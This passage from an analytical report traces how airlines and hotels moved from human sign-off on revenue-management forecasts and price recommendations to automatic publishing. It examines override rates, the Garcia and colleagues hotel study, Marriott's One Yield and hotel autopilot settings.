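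There is also no good published override rate for airline forecasts. Figures from other industries suggest that such a rate would depend more on how much time analysts have than on how much they trust the software. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* reports that forecasters at a food manufacturer adjusted 91% of the software's forecasts, while four forecasters at a retailer adjusted only about 8%. A large airline is much more like the retailer, which had more than 26,000 forecasts a week. Adjusting 8% of them still meant over 500 changes a week for each forecaster.

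One wrong forecast can reduce revenue on every flight at once. In October 2013, United Airlines executives told investors that the airline had sold too many cheap seats too early (*Q3 FY2013 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2013). The forecast had underestimated how many people would book close to departure, so the system opened cheap classes well in advance, and the planes flew very full at disappointing fares. The problem grew in mid-September, when holidaymakers gave way to business travellers, who book late.

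United corrected the forecast in two steps. In October it shifted expected bookings towards the last weeks before departure, and in November it planned to give recent trends more weight than the previous year's history. Because the airline sold tickets up to 11 months ahead, it expected the benefit to build only over the first half of 2014. Analysts approving individual prices might not have caught the mistake. Selling some cheap seats months ahead is normal, so each decision would have looked reasonable, and the pattern was visible only across many flights.

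### When booking history lost its value

In 2013 United could correct its forecast by giving more weight to recent months, but this did not help in the spring of 2020 because recent months contained almost nothing but cancellations. The pandemic is therefore a useful test of the main argument for keeping analysts, that people can respond when the future stops resembling the past.

United Airlines' slide deck *UP from the Abyss* (May 2022) describes how the airline improvised. At first it cut its schedule sharply, and the number of no-shows became very unpredictable. While it had far more seats than passengers, it chose to "turn off" the forecasts. The Littlewood example suggests why. A system that relied on 2019 bookings would keep protecting 43 seats for high-fare passengers, though perhaps five would now appear. If 70 people wanted the low fare, the airline would turn away 13 of them even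 though the plane had room for everyone.

Turning off the forecasts solved that problem but left United without a guide once passengers came back. Travel restrictions kept changing, and each new wave of infections differed from the last. United's staff relied heavily on features the system already had and wished for others. Analysts could recognise much faster than the software that the old pattern no longer held, but they were probably no better at predicting the new one, since they had no experience of a pandemic on this scale either.

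Amadeus, whose revenue management system many airlines use, had to keep the abnormal months of the pandemic from distorting its forecasts. The system normally estimated demand from a year of departed flights, then fine-tuned the estimate with live sales for upcoming flights. During the shutdown, Amadeus froze the historical data at its pre-pandemic state. This kept the forecasts stable, but everyone knew they were out of date, so analysts intervened to correct them for their flights.

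This was a lot of work. *Airline Revenue Management*, a master's thesis, describes how one airline's forecasting team created additional reports, worked more closely together and looked for ways to make the system usable in such conditions. Among other things, the thesis recommended that the team improve its understanding of how the system worked. It is a little worrying that the team needed this advice when its adjustments mattered most.

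Amadeus then automated part of the correction. Its new method, Active Forecast Adjustment, compares actual with expected bookings on flights that are still on sale and changes the forecast to reduce the difference. A few months of sales are too little data to estimate a complete forecast, so the method keeps the old seasonal patterns and differences between days of the week, on the assumption that they will persist. It updates total demand, the timing of bookings and what customers are willing to pay. For example, if bookings for all departures next month are 30% below the forecast, the software can lower the whole market's forecast without waiting for an analyst to notice.

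The Scandinavian airline SAS tested the method first. In a case study published by Amadeus, the leader of SAS's revenue management systems team reports very positive results for forecast accuracy, though companies rarely publish case studies about dissatisfied customers. Amadeus also suggests that a 10% improvement in accuracy can raise revenue by as much as 1%. That may be true where the rest of the system works well, but at the airline whose analysts inflated their forecasts, a more accurate forecast would have lowered revenue.

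Analysts still had a role in this work. PROS's *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times* still offers airlines tools for dealing with bad data after a disruption, and someone has to decide which weeks count as bad. But Amadeus expected its automatic adjustment to remain useful after normal booking history returned, so a correction that analysts had made by hand in an emergency was becoming a routine function of the software.

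## Hotel managers receive price recommendations, 1990s to early 2020s

Airlines let their systems open and close fare classes without approval, but hotel software mostly issued recommendations. Guests kept seeing the old price until a manager accepted the new one. Sign-off therefore lasted much longer in hotels than in airlines, though it often involved little checking. In records from nine European hotels, managers ignored most recommendations and usually copied the rest exactly.

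### Why hotels kept approval

INFORMS (2011) dates the widespread use of revenue management systems in hotels to the early 1990s, about ten years after American Airlines decided to automate its booking limits. Human approval was more practical for hotels than for airlines because each hotel has far fewer prices to set. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022) uses a sample of nine European hotels. The manager of the median hotel had to enter about 300 prices to cover every arrival date in the next two months. At that rate, the coming year would require about 1,800 prices. An airline with 6,000 departures a day that sells tickets 11 months ahead has about two million flights on sale, each with several fare classes.

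Even 1,800 prices are a lot for one person to check. The software at these hotels changed a typical recommendation about once a week, so the manager would have received about 260 new ones a day. Checking them at ten seconds each would take about 43 minutes. A full-time revenue manager can find that time, but most of the nine hotels were family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and their managers spent only a small part of the week on pricing.

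Large chains had a similar problem. In *A New Program Launched by Carlson Hotels Breaks the Property System Paradigm* (2009), Paula Winkler, then chief information officer of Carlson Hotels, said that airlines employed large groups of experienced analysts who did only revenue management, while a hotel operator had to run a 24-hour business with many other tasks. Carlson found that even the simplest systems required more analysis than its operators had time for.

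A chain could not simply take pricing decisions away from hotel managers. Under a franchise, a separate company runs the hotel and pays to use the brand. It loses money if the price is wrong, so it has good reason to insist on setting the price itself. General managers were also used to deciding prices. In CoStar's *hotel revenue managers reliance on automation increases but learning curve remains*, Christina Pedersen of Aimbridge Hospitality, which runs hotels for their owners, calls the move to software recommendations "a whole culture shift".

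### Price optimisation at InterContinental and Carlson

Early hotel systems borrowed their methods from airlines and mainly restricted cheap rates on busy nights, which helps little when a hotel rarely sells out. In the late 2000s, two chains introduced price optimisation, which estimates how demand responds to price and proposes the most profitable price for every night, busy or quiet.

InterContinental, then the world's largest hotel group by number of rooms, launched its price optimisation module in 2009. *Retail Price Optimization at InterContinental Hotels Group* (Koushik, Higbie and Eister, 2012) describes it as the first large-scale use of price optimisation in the hotel business. The module calculated room rates from occupancy, competitors' prices and price elasticity, which measures how much bookings fall as the price rises. InterContinental managers told Sam Ransbotham in *Complexity's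 Competitive Edge* that it produced a rate for every hotel for each of the next 365 days. They also described working with regional teams and individual hotels to teach them about pricing, which suggests that the chain could not impose the rates.

By 2011, 2,077 hotels had the module, and the chain credited it with a 2.7% increase in revenue, according to INFORMS's *2011 Edelman Finalist InterContinental Hotels*. This figure comes from the company's own annual review and reflects both the software and how hotels used its recommendations. If hotels followed only half of them, following all of them might have raised revenue much more, or less if managers were rejecting the bad ones. The launch announcement, Hospitality Net's *IHG Launches Price Optimization Module*, quotes the head of a company that owned six of the chain's hotels, who reported good results from "following the system generated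 price recommendations". His or her account doesn't show how often other owners followed them.

Carlson divided the work between head office and the hotels. Winkler asks why a chain should burden 1,000 hoteliers with managing a demand forecast when a central team of experts could do it for all of them. Carlson therefore centralised forecasting in 2007 and then added software that proposed prices to each hotel. Hoteliers could accept or refuse these prices but no longer managed the forecast, which was nearly the reverse of the airlines' arrangement. A hotelier who expected a local festival to fill the town could raise the price, but had to rely on head office to correct the forecast.

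All of Carlson's North American hotels had the software by March 2011. *Carlson Rezidor Hotel Group Maximizes Revenue Through Improved Demand Management* (Pekgün and colleagues, 2013) reports that hotels that complied with the recommendations consistently improved revenue by 2–4% over hotels that did not, a gain worth more than $16 million a year. The chain evidently tracked which hotels complied.

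The comparison is weak evidence that compliance caused the difference. Managers who follow a new system may also be better at the rest of their job, or work in markets that the software handles well. For example, if a large local employer closes, a manager may reject a series of recommendations that are now too high. The hotel would count as noncompliant and its revenue would fall, even if the manager was right every time. Showing that compliance caused the difference would have required Carlson to choose at random which hotels followed the recommendations.

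Both chains' headline results are about revenue, so they don't show how managers treated individual recommendations. Finding that out requires a record of each recommendation and what the manager did next.

### Nine hotels, day by day

Garcia and colleagues obtained such records from an anonymous European company that recommends prices to hundreds of independent hotels. They had almost 6 million daily observations, each for one type of room on one arrival date, and about 60,000 bookings. The data covered about 14 months at each of nine hotels, eight in resorts and one in a city.

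The software used each hotel's bookings, the weather, events, public holidays and competitors' prices. Managers decided each day whether to log in. If they did, they saw the current and recommended prices for each room and could accept a set of recommendations with one click. To choose a different price, they had to open another screen and type it in. No new price reached the booking websites until the manager confirmed it.

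Managers changed a given price about once every 35 days, while the recommendation for it changed about once every seven days. The researchers also say that managers changed prices monthly and that recommendations changed four times as often, so the ratio is between four and five.

Much of the delay had little to do with the hotel market. In the 2022 paper's breakdown of price changes by weekday, one hotel made 47% of its changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays. Another made about half on Tuesdays and Saturdays and hardly any on Thursdays. Where comparable figures exist, recommendations changed much more evenly through the week. Demand for a room in August is unlikely to jump every Tuesday in spring, so the pattern mostly reflects when the manager had time.

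Managers also approved prices in batches. In about 22,000 cases, they accepted the recommendation for a type of room on every night of a week, and these cases account for 52% of all price changes. On days when managers accepted at least one whole week, they changed 118 prices on average, compared with 73 on other days. Some accepted hundreds of prices in a day without typing one of their own. They are unlikely to have considered each night separately.

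Managers were less neglectful than the monthly average suggests. They changed the price of a standard room on 11% of days in the last two weeks before arrival, compared with under 5% of days in the last 100. At the two largest hotels, most guests booked within 30 days of arrival. Managers therefore spent more of their limited time on prices that customers were about to pay, and the median customer could expect a price to change about every two weeks.

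### What the acceptance rates measure

The 84% rate at which managers copied recommendations exactly counts only the prices they changed. If the software issued 100 new recommendations and managers changed prices a quarter as often, they would make about 25 changes, copying the recommendation in 21 and setting their own price in four. A vendor could truthfully report that managers accepted 84% of the recommendations they acted on, and an observer that they accepted 21% of all recommendations.

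The other 75 were not all rejections. If the recommendation for a room moves from 100 to 104, then 107, then 110 before the manager logs in, accepting 110 makes 104 and 107 irrelevant, and the manager may never have seen them. Unread and rejected recommendations look the same in the records.

The 84% also comes from a selected group. To exclude earlier disagreements, Garcia and colleagues used only cases in which the price had matched the recommendation at the last change. These made up 34% of the observations and 58% of the price changes. Across all price changes, managers copied the recommendation 67% of the time, ranging from about half at one hotel to over 90% at another. Together, the 84% and 67% rates imply that managers copied the recommendation only about 40% of the time when they had previously set a different price. Managers who had departed from the recommendation were thus much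 more likely to do so again for the same room and date. At the 67% rate, the illustration would have about 17 copies instead of 21.

Other published figures are even harder to compare. Revenue Analytics, the vendor that helped InterContinental build its module, reports that one customer's users accept 75% of recommendations and that the customer considers a 25% override rate healthy. Those users are a little less compliant than the managers behind the 84% figure if the customer counts only the recommendations that users act on, but far more compliant if it counts every recommendation.

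Participants in a study reported in Hospitality Upgrade's *please please get us some automation* said they overrode price recommendations about 39% of the time. In *Optimized to Fail*, Tess McGoldrick's summary of research by Breffni Noone and Sherri Kimes, 54% of respondents said they overrode their system regularly. The 54% is a share of people, not of prices, so it could include someone who overrides one price every Monday. The 194 people surveyed included owners, vendors and consultants as well as hoteliers. Self-reports are also likely to overstate overrides, because people remember the prices they argued about better than those they never opened.

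| Source | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 84% copied | Price changes where the previous price had matched the recommendation |
| Garcia and colleagues | 67% copied | All price changes |
| Illustration above | About 21% copied | All new recommendations |
| Revenue Analytics | 75% accepted | Recommendations to one customer's users |
| Hospitality Upgrade | 39% overridden | Price recommendations, as participants recalled them |
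| McGoldrick | 54% override regularly | People who answered a survey |

### Why managers copied the largest changes

When the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, managers who changed the price copied the recommendation 95% of the time, compared with 84% overall, although a careful manager might be expected to examine large changes more closely than small ones. Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model of how a manager spends time.

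In the model, the best price depends on three pieces of information. The software has one. Another comes to the manager's mind as soon as they think about the room, for example that the chef is on leave. The manager can find out the last only with some effort. The hotel's loss grows with the square of the pricing error, so a price that is 10% off costs four times as much as one that is 5% off. The manager then decides in steps:

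1. The manager sees the current price and the recommendation, and decides whether the matter is worth any attention. If not, the old price stays.
2. Paying attention has a small cost and brings to mind what the manager already knows about the room.
3. The manager either copies the recommendation with one click or makes the effort to find out more and types in a price.

Paying attention and working out a price both take more effort when the manager is busy. The researchers estimate that the extra effort of working out a price is about ten times the effort of paying attention in the first place.

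If the software proposes a 2% change, only managers with time to spare will look at it, and they also have time to work out their own price. A 15% change is important enough that very busy managers look too, and they accept it with a click. Managers therefore looked at large recommendations more often but scrutinized them less. This is the most worrying result in the study for anyone relying on sign-off to catch serious errors, because a large mistake by the software would also appear as a large recommended change.

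The relation between the recommendations and the prices managers typed in themselves was close to a straight line, which favours the explanation based on time. If managers had copied large changes because they thought a large change meant the software had good information, such as news of a concert, the prices they typed in should also have followed large recommendations more closely than small ones.

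In the model, the vendor also has a reason to exaggerate. Software can update a price without effort, so the vendor wants more frequent changes than a busy manager thinks worthwhile. Managers pay attention to large changes, so the vendor gains by making changes look larger. Suppose a room is priced at 100 and the software's information supports a price of 110. The vendor might set the software to recommend 112. A manager who knows about the exaggeration will read 112 as 110, but one who accepts the recommendation as it stands will charge 112. The vendor does best by weighing the extra price changes against these errors. Across the nine hotels, the researchers estimate that recommendations exaggerated changes by a factor of about 1.2, as in this example. The estimates for individual hotels imply factors from about 1.1 to 1.7.

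The evidence for exaggeration comes from the prices that managers typed in themselves, which moved by only 0.72% on average for every 1% change in the recommendation. If managers were only undoing the exaggeration, its factor would be 1/0.72, or 1.39. The researchers' estimate is lower, at 1.2, because managers typed in prices mainly when they disagreed with the recommendation, and this would make manual prices move less than the recommendation even without exaggeration. In the example, a manager who knows something that adds 2 to the best price of 110 can copy the recommended 112 and be exactly right. A manager who knows something that subtracts 6 wants 104 and has reason to type it in, because copying would overshoot by 8.

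Garcia and colleagues inferred this from managers' behaviour because they had no access to the pricing algorithm. They also assumed that managers knew how much the vendor exaggerated. Managers who dislike moving far from the old price could also produce a figure like 0.72, even if the vendor did not exaggerate at all. The vendor had a motive to exaggerate, but the data cannot prove that it did.

### What waiting for approval cost

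Garcia and colleagues then used the model to compare manager approval with full delegation, in which every price is published automatically. They measured the profit a hotel loses by not charging the best prices, with the loss under no price changes set at 100%.

| Arrangement | Reduction in mispricing loss across the nine hotels |
|---|---|
| Managers set prices without recommendations, counting the cost of their time | 0–0.4% |
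| Managers approve recommendations, counting the cost of their time | 0.2–1.6% |
| Managers approve recommendations, ignoring the cost of their time | 1–3% |
| Software sets prices alone | 4–36% |

About 80% of the gain from delegation came from changing prices more often. Another 10% came from removing the exaggeration, which serves no purpose when nobody has to be persuaded, and the last 10% came from saving managers' effort. Software that kept exaggerating would do nearly as well. At the hotel with the most to gain, it would cut the loss by 33% instead of 36%.

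Delegation does better in this comparison even though the software has less information than the manager. When the software sets prices alone, it uses only its own information, so the reduction in loss equals its share of the information that determines the best price. That share was 4% at one hotel and 36% at another. Managers rarely found time to use their information, which was more valuable than the software's. According to the paper's text, it was at least five times as valuable, but the paper's estimates for the nine hotels combined imply a ratio closer to two.

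A 36% cut in mispricing losses also raises revenue by far less than 36%. As a rough estimate, if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and an extra guest costs the hotel nothing, a price 10% above or below the best one loses 1% of revenue. In the combined estimates, the typical gap between the current and the best price is about 7%, which would lose about 0.5% of revenue. The software would recover a little under a third of that, or about 0.15%. A hotel with revenue of €1.5 million would gain a little over €2,000 a year. The gain would be larger if guests were more sensitive to price, but probably still well below the 2–4% that Carlson reported.

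The model probably understates the benefit of approval because it treats each day as a separate decision. When a manager corrects a price on Monday, the better price usually stays on sale for weeks, but the model counts the improvement only for Monday. In the sample used for the model, managers changed about 4% of prices on a given day. Even if they had chosen those prices at random and corrected them perfectly, they would have removed only about 4% of the loss as the model counts it. The estimate of 1–3% is therefore low largely because of this counting method. Garcia and colleagues call a fully dynamic version of the model an obvious extension.

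The calculation also gives a price 200 days before arrival the same weight as one the week before. Managers changed prices more often close to arrival, when most guests booked, so weighting each day by its bookings would probably make them look better.

The model also doesn't test whether anyone's prices were right. It assumes that the software's information is correct once the exaggeration is removed, and that managers' departures from the recommendations are correct too. If a manager cut a price out of nerves, the model would treat the cut as valuable local knowledge and understate the benefit of delegation. It would overstate the benefit if the software's information was wrong. The researchers had booking data but fitted this model only to prices and recommendations. The gain from delegation is a simulated result, because no hotel in the study handed its pricing over to the software.

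The 2022 paper used the same nine hotels but estimated how guests respond to price by assuming that managers' departures from the recommendation reflected delays and local costs, not extra knowledge of demand. It argued that the vendor trained hotels to pass on what they knew, so the software already had that information. If this is right, delegation gives up very little and could gain more than 4–36%. If the later paper is right, the manager's knowledge is worth more than the software's, and a hotel should look for cheaper ways to use it. The weekday pattern supports the 2022 paper's assumption for much of the delay, but it provides little evidence about the minority of prices that managers typed in themselves.

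The sample limits the result further. The vendor that supplied the data also sells these recommendations. The researchers chose hotels that had long experience of the system and no neighbour using the same vendor. Most of these hotels had managers with many other duties. A large city hotel with a full-time revenue manager could be quite different, as the researchers' simulations show. When they doubled the variation in the burden of working out a price, so that managers more often had time to do it, approval could beat delegation, provided that managers held enough of the information.

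The direction of the finding is still believable for small hotels. It rests mainly on the fact that prices stayed the same for weeks while recommendations kept changing, which is true regardless of the model. The size of the gain is much less certain. Some vendors already offered to publish prices automatically, and this study gave small hotels a reason to consider it.

### Why managers override

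The nine hotels' records show what managers did but not why. For *Heuristics and biases in human–algorithm interaction and hotel revenue management override decision-making* (2024), Mohammed and Denizci Guillet interviewed 20 revenue managers, analysts and directors with experience in more than 25 markets. Their industry report, *Enhancing Revenue Management System Performance through Human-Algorithm Interaction* (2024), adds a survey of 172 hotel revenue managers.

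The two most common influences on overrides were anchoring and overconfidence. Anchoring means starting from a familiar number, such as last year's rate or a recent result, and moving too little from it. Overconfidence means overestimating one's ability to set a better price than the system. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet trace it to managers' strong belief in their local knowledge and to software that doesn't show how it calculated its recommendation. Managers also matched competitors' prices, repeated overrides that had worked before and kept prices low for fear of losing bookings.

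Anchoring had mixed effects. It could help when recent results contained information the software had not yet processed, but some managers used it only to comply with company policy. Overconfidence more often did harm, especially when managers had little data and wanted immediate results. A survey cannot fully separate cause from effect, since falling revenue may also give managers more reason to intervene.

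Some overrides may have less to do with bias than with having to defend a price to someone else. One speaker in CoStar's article points out that a revenue manager who can't explain the system's decision is in a very difficult position. If the owner asks why a room costs 240 when the hotel across the street charges 190, "we match the competition" is an easier answer than "the software chose it". Mohammed and Denizci Guillet warn managers not to let pressure from owners and other interested parties drive their overrides, but a manager whose job depends on the owner may find that advice hard to follow.

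The records from the nine hotels support only some of these explanations. Managers responded to recommended increases and cuts in almost the same way. Each 1% change in the recommendation, up or down, raised the chance of a price change by about 16%. Fear of losing bookings should have made them resist increases more. Anchoring fits better, since managers' own prices moved less than the recommendations. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet also describe a preference for leaving prices as they are, which would explain why managers ignored so many recommendations. Lack of time explains this too, and it accounts for the busy Tuesdays and idle Sundays much more easily. Training may reduce a bias, but it would not free another 43 minutes a day for a manager who lacks time.

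Their report also distinguishes input overrides, which change the forecast or other data, from output overrides, which change the recommended price. Like Bacon's advice to airlines, it favours input overrides, but recommends output overrides for urgent cases. For a family hotel, though, correcting one price is much simpler than working out which part of a forecast is wrong.

Managers who relied on anchoring often believed that their changes would teach the system to make better recommendations. Garcia and colleagues found limited support for this belief at the nine hotels. After a manager set a different price, the software issued a new recommendation almost immediately in 83% of cases, but only 13% of these new recommendations matched the manager's price. The software may have learned something from the other changes without adopting the manager's price.

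The report's best-known kind of rule is that managers should override no more than 20% of the system's decisions, so that they don't disrupt its learning. In the sample with the 84% copying rate, managers typed in their own price in 16% of price changes, which is within the limit. But they also left about three-quarters of new recommendations unused, and if those count as overrides, they far exceeded it. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet also find that hotels have no objective measure of whether an override succeeded, which makes it difficult to defend 20% or any other limit.

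## Hotels let the software publish prices, 2016 to 2026

At the nine European hotels, managers had to confirm every new price before guests could see it. Marriott was removing that step by December 2016. It had become the world's largest hotel company three months earlier by buying Starwood. Its older brands shared one revenue management system, One Yield. Marriott's notices to hotel owners record which decisions the software took over and what managers could still change.

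### From option to removed control

One Yield recommended retail rates, the prices for guests without a negotiated discount, based partly on competitors' prices. A second program, High Performance Pricing, sent the rates to the reservation system. According to Marriott's *Revenue Management Glossary of Acronyms and Terms*, users could preview rates in that program before publishing them, and it alerted them if a rate was above a maximum or below a minimum. Of the five roles, these users had the one of approving each recommendation.

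Managers also controlled availability. For example, a hotel might offer the same room at retail rates of 159, 179 and 199, then close the cheaper ones as a busy night filled up, much as an airline closes fare classes. One Yield also recommended how many rooms of each type to put on sale. Marriott's *Q4 2016 Revenue Management Update* (2016) announced changes to all three decisions:

| Decision | Position in December 2016 | What the hotel could choose |
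|---|---|---|
| Publishing retail rates | Marriott was extending automatic publishing to all Marriott-branded hotels | Whether to turn it on |
| Number of rooms on sale | The optimiser could run automatically at 22 trial hotels | Whether to use this feature |
| Opening and closing rates | Automatic in version 2; a pilot at 101 hotels had begun in November and was due to go live in February 2017 | Nothing directly |

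Before the last change reached hotels, Marriott told them to keep only one retail rate programme for each group of similar rooms, because more complicated arrangements would not work well in version 2. The hotel in the example would replace its three rates with a single rate that varied by date, so its manager could no longer raise the price by closing the cheaper rates.

Marriott (2016) had said in March that it wanted managers to influence the demand figures entering the system instead of adjusting the recommendations it produced. Bacon gave airlines similar advice, but Marriott built it into the software.

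In little more than a year, control over availability went from manual to optionally automatic, and then to automatic with no manual option. It is unclear whether retail pricing went as far. Automatic publishing stayed off unless a hotel turned it on, and Marriott's notices over the next three years contain no sign that the company made it compulsory.

### What happened after 2017

Marriott introduced version 2 in 21 waves of about 190 to 270 hotels, each with 14 weeks of preparation. Marriott's *One Yield version 2 Launching March 13* (2017) explains that trial hotels found it much harder to adapt if they were not already using the price and inventory optimisers. Every hotel needed at least one person who had passed an exam on the system.

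By January 2018, all Marriott Rewards hotels in the US and Canada had version 2. Newly opened hotels in the programme used only that version, which sent "hurdles" (these work like bid prices) to the reservation system as soon as a new hotel could take bookings. Managers at these hotels had no earlier routine of opening and closing rates to give up.

Marriott also let fewer people intervene. Users who missed the exam deadline would be able to view the system but not change anything. Marriott's *Revenue Management Brand Standards Now Restrict Third-Party Access* (2018) barred outside revenue managers from its systems altogether, to protect its data.

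Automatic availability also helped the chain enforce its own policies. When Version 2 forecast occupancy below 85% for a night within the next 90 days, it set aside at least 3–5% of the hotel's rooms for the Explore Rate, a discount under a programme run with the human resources department. If a 300-room hotel expects to be 95% full but its manager has forgotten to enter a group of 60 rooms, the system forecasts 75% and releases at least 9 to 15 discounted rooms. The manager has to correct the group forecast to stop this. Marriott's *Webinar Materials* (2017) describes a similar change for booking sites and other intermediaries. The software would limit their rooms on busy nights, taking into account each channel's cost and Marriott's wider strategy.

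Marriott's *One Yield v2 2017 Year-End Update* (2018) reports that revenue per available room grew by a median of 1.4 percentage points more at pilot hotels than at comparison hotels without the new version. For a 100-room hotel earning $105 per room per night, that would be about $54,000 a year. Median occupancy rose by 1.1% and the average price did not fall, so most of the gain seems to have come from selling more rooms. Marriott's managers may have been closing cheap rates too early, as Western Airlines' analysts apparently did.

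The comparison group makes this better evidence than Carlson's contrast between compliant and noncompliant hotels. But version 2 changed the forecasts, the optimisation and the controls together, so the result doesn't show how much Marriott gained by taking the switch away from managers. Marriott also doesn't say how it chose the pilot hotels.

According to the same update, hotels gained more if they overrode the system no more than 15% of the time. This comparison has the same weakness as Carlson's, since hotels with poor forecasts have more reason to override. Marriott also doesn't say what the 15% is a share of. The figure does show that hotels could still override the system after managers lost direct control over opening and closing rates.

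Many managers disliked the change. Marriott acknowledged in its *One Yield version 2 Update* (2018) that users had struggled, and attributed this to their continued focus on outputs. It told them to override only with specific information, such as news of an event, and warned that frequent overrides made the demand forecast less accurate. That is plausible, because a manager who raises a price or refuses bookings changes the sales record the system learns from. A dashboard let the companies that run franchised hotels see how often each hotel overrode the system. Marriott's *One Yield System Self Audit Tool* (2019) let hotels check their own override trends and settings. Marriott therefore had override data from thousands of hotels, far more than any published study, but does not appear to have released it.

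Marriott's *One Yield Enhancement* (2019) gave owners one new manual control. Hotel managers could limit the number of standard rooms on sale, which would leave more premium rooms to sell and reduce free upgrades. By then Marriott had installed One Yield at 4,800 hotels under its older brands and 1,800 former Starwood hotels.

When bookings collapsed in March 2020, Marriott (2020) told hotels to keep their inputs to One Yield accurate. This was consistent with its earlier advice, but hard to follow when nobody could predict the next month's demand.

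A form of approval remained for group bookings. FDD Ninja's *What revenue management services will Springhill Suites By Marriott provide to the franchisee?* quotes a 2025 franchise document for hotels that buy Marriott's advisory services. Unless the hotel instructs otherwise, Marriott can offer groups any price in the range that its software recommends. The hotel has to approve prices outside the agreed range, and must respond within one hour if the group arrives in the next six months, or three hours if it arrives later. Approval is practical for group prices because each one covers many rooms and the customer can wait an hour, whereas someone booking a single room online expects a price at once.

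### How autopilot settings work

Independent hotels and smaller groups can buy automatic publishing as a feature of their pricing software, often under the name Autopilot. It works only if the software's connection to the hotel's other systems permits it. RMS, a maker of hotel management software, offers several links to IDeaS, a large revenue management vendor. An older link provides recommendations from IDeaS, and a newer one lets IDeaS overwrite the hotel's rates, except where staff have entered a rate by hand on a reservation.

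Hotels that turn the feature on usually keep control of some dates. At Mews, another hotel software company, autopilot accepts recommendations for all upcoming dates except those the hotel excludes, such as a festival weekend or the last few days before every arrival. The software also does not change fixed prices.

Cloudbeds' *How to use the AI Autopilot feature* describes a system that can publish new prices as often as every hour, within a minimum and maximum for each room type. Hotels can exclude the next 7 or 30 days and lock individual prices. Clicking Accept on a recommendation also locks that price, so the software stops updating it until the hotel unlocks it.

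Hotels can also tell Cloudbeds to ignore small price changes, and this setting can conflict with the price limits. If a room costs 97 and the manager raises the minimum to 100, the software may propose 100. But if it is set to ignore changes smaller than 5, the room stays at 97, below the new minimum.

Mistakes in the limits can be more serious. When a manager saves new limits, Cloudbeds usually recommends replacements for any prices outside them within five minutes, and autopilot publishes the replacements in its next update. A manager who accidentally gives suites the limits meant for single rooms could reprice every unlocked suite for months ahead. Cloudbeds warns users to check their limits before saving and advises a trial of 7–14 days with autopilot off. Two weeks is long enough to spot absurd prices but too short to learn whether the software increases revenue, because most of the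 rooms it prices will still be unsold.

Prostay's manual *Automated pricing with Autopilot*, which the company last checked in August 2026, describes separate pricing strategies that respond to occupancy, the day of the week, the season and other factors. The hotel sets each strategy either to suggest prices or to apply them automatically, so it might automate its weekend premium but still approve changes based on occupancy.

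Together, these strategies can produce a very high price. With Prostay's default settings, a busy Saturday in peak season could be marked up 25% for the season, 15% for the weekend and 10% for high occupancy, which turns a base price of 100 into 1.25 × 1.15 × 1.10 × 100, or about 158. The hotel's maximum may stop the increase earlier, and a daily cap of 5%, 15% or 25% slows it down. Under the default cap of 15%, the price reaches 115 on the first day, 132 on the second, 152 on the third and 158 on the fourth. This gives anyone checking the prices a few days to notice an unwanted increase.

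| Setting | Where it appears | Role it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or locked price | Mews, Cloudbeds | Setting each price |
| Autopilot off for some dates | Mews, Cloudbeds | Setting each price or approving each recommendation |
| Suggestions only | Prostay | Approving each recommendation |
| Minimum and maximum price | Prostay, Cloudbeds | Setting limits |
| Daily cap on changes | Prostay | Setting limits |
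| Log of automatic changes | Prostay | Auditing results |

The table doesn't include review by exception, the usual design at airlines. When a Prostay strategy would push a price past the maximum, the software holds it at the maximum without asking anyone whether to go higher. A manager can choose in advance which dates or strategies need approval, but the software doesn't pick out unusual cases for review. Some other vendors do offer hotels review by exception, as Garcia and colleagues mention.

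Prostay makes it easier to stop approving prices than to approve them all at once. Accepting every waiting suggestion brings up a confirmation message, but switching a strategy to automatic takes one click and no confirmation. Prostay also marks automatic changes on its calendar as manual overrides, so an override rate calculated from the calendar would count the software's decisions as the manager's. Telling them apart requires the separate activity log.

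At least one hotel moved gradually from approving prices to publishing them automatically. RoomPriceGenie's *Autopilot*, a sales page for pricing software, quotes Michael Gehring of Hotel Piz Mitgel, who says the hotel began by checking the rates, gained confidence and then "switched on complete automation". This fits the usual idea of fading sign-off better than anything in the histories of American's DINAMO. But Gehring is one satisfied customer chosen by the vendor, and the hotel may have gained confidence because the prices were good or simply because it saw no obvious mistakes for a few weeks.

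Vendors have also begun to question the limits that managers set. Hospitality Net's *RoomPriceGenie Enhances Revenue Management Transparency with Price Explanations* (2026) describes a feature that explains each recommendation and flags any of the hotelier's own pricing rules that may be holding back revenue. This could help a hotel that set its maximum price before demand rose. It could also persuade a manager to remove a limit set for another reason, such as keeping regular guests.

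### How many hotels use it

No independent figure seems to exist for the share of hotels that let software publish prices automatically, or for the share of dates priced this way. The available surveys measure something broader. In h2c's *AI & Automation in Hospitality* (2025), a survey of 171 hotel chains, 40% of respondents said they used AI in revenue management, which could mean anything from forecasting to fully automatic pricing. The survey's sponsors include IDeaS, Cloudbeds and other hotel software companies.

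The share of hotels using AI could also be far from 40%, because 40% is the share of chains. The sample included 19 large chains with 8,224 hotels and 120 small ones with 1,269. The chains using AI could have had anywhere from about 6% of the sample's hotels, if all of them were small, to about 90%, if they included every large and medium-sized chain. This range assumes that each chain used AI at all its hotels or none, which is unlikely at a chain of franchises.

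Respondents rated their comfort with AI-driven pricing decisions at 6.4 out of 10 on average, and 44% thought revenue management was among the functions most likely to become fully automated within five years. This suggests that many chains did not consider the work fully automated in 2025.

Hotel Technology News' *New Smart Decision Guide Highlights Why AI-Powered Revenue Management Has Become a Strategic Imperative for Hotels* (2025) gives an even higher figure, saying that 89% of hotel executives used some form of AI or automation in their revenue strategies. That figure could include executives whose hotels approve every software recommendation by hand.

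Vendors' customer counts also don't separate automatic publishing from recommendations. IDeaS reports more than 30,000 properties, according to h2c's list of sponsors, and its competitor Duetto reports more than 20,000, according to Cloudbeds' *Duetto GameChanger*. Cloudbeds says in Hospitality Net's *Could Using Algorithms To Set Hotel Rates Become Illegal?* that hotels "often" use a set-it-and-forget-it feature, but it doesn't give a number. Marriott's 6,600 hotels on One Yield are the largest group with a documented move towards automatic control, but the company has not said how many of them publish retail prices automatically.

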